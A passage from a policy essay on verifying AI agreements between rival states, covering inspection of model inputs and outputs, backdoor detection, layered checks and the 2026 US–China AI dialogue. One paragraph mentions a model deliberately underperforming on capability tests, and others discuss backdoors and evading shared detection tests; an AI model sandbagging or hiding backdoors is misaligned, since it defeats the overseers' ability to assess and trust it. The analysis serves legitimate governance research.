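Cankaya's proposal comes close to this. Its most demanding goal is to catch a rival secretly using an approved model for a forbidden purpose. Inspectors would examine the recorded inputs and outputs, and wouldn't need to know whether a backdoor made the use possible. This works if the forbidden content is visible in the text, as it would be in the laboratory, but it would miss a subtly wrong answer to a customer.

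Other proposals focus on identifying the model correctly. Baker and colleagues outline ways to detect backdoors in chips. For models, they want the verifying state to establish which models, data and code the rival used, so that it can run whatever tests the agreement requires. They leave open which tests would achieve an agreement's aims. Scher and Thiergart discuss the related problem of a model that deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities, which they think may be impossible to rule out for sufficiently advanced systems. A 2025 brief by scientific advisers to the United Nations lists what inspectors can verify now or soon, including the amount and location of computing power, the origin of training data and compliance with safety evaluations.

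People who think such verification could work have mostly shown that it is plausible. Baker and colleagues found a possible solution to every implementation problem they identified. They describe six largely independent layers of checks: chip security features, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. But they expect that a state could get around the technical layers until research and infrastructure improve substantially. The AViD report's findings are similar. Proving which version of a model is running appears feasible with current methods, but many of the approaches aren't ready for use at scale, and self-verifying chips inside an adversary's data centre probably won't be enough on their own.

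Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest, because they need no new technology. Their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. A secret data centre requires a large staff, but a few engineers could plant a backdoor without their colleagues knowing.

*The GPT Dilemma* (2024) is more cautious about inspections. It compares them with those under the 1987 INF Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which covered intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors counted missiles, checked serial numbers and watched crews destroy the weapons, while learning little else. Similar inspections of data centres would have to be developed further before anyone could judge whether they are feasible. A state might also hide a test result that revealed a military ability, such as tracking an opponent's mobile nuclear launchers.

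Missiles are also easier to verify because an inspector who counts them at a declared base knows how many are there, while an inspector who has every weight of a model may still not know whether it has a backdoor. The hopeful proposals are best at establishing which model ran, but none offers a way to rule out a backdoor in it.

### The US–China dialogue

The two governments have not begun to negotiate anything like this in public. Presidents Trump and Xi ended their September 2026 summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*), but they did set up a dialogue. Both governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe the dialogue as a way to exchange views on risks and benefits, and add a channel for reporting incidents. Neither mentions inspections, access to weights or backdoors.

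In November, before the US and Chinese presidents met again in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports both his remark and Trump's reluctance in September to add new guardrails.

Sharing test methods would be a modest step towards inspection, because the two states would need some agreement on what a valid test is. But sharing the backdoor tests a state relies on could make evasion easier.

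One side could use the incident channel to warn the other about a trigger it had found. But it might prefer to say nothing, since a warning would reveal to the rival which trigger had failed and perhaps how the detector works. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.
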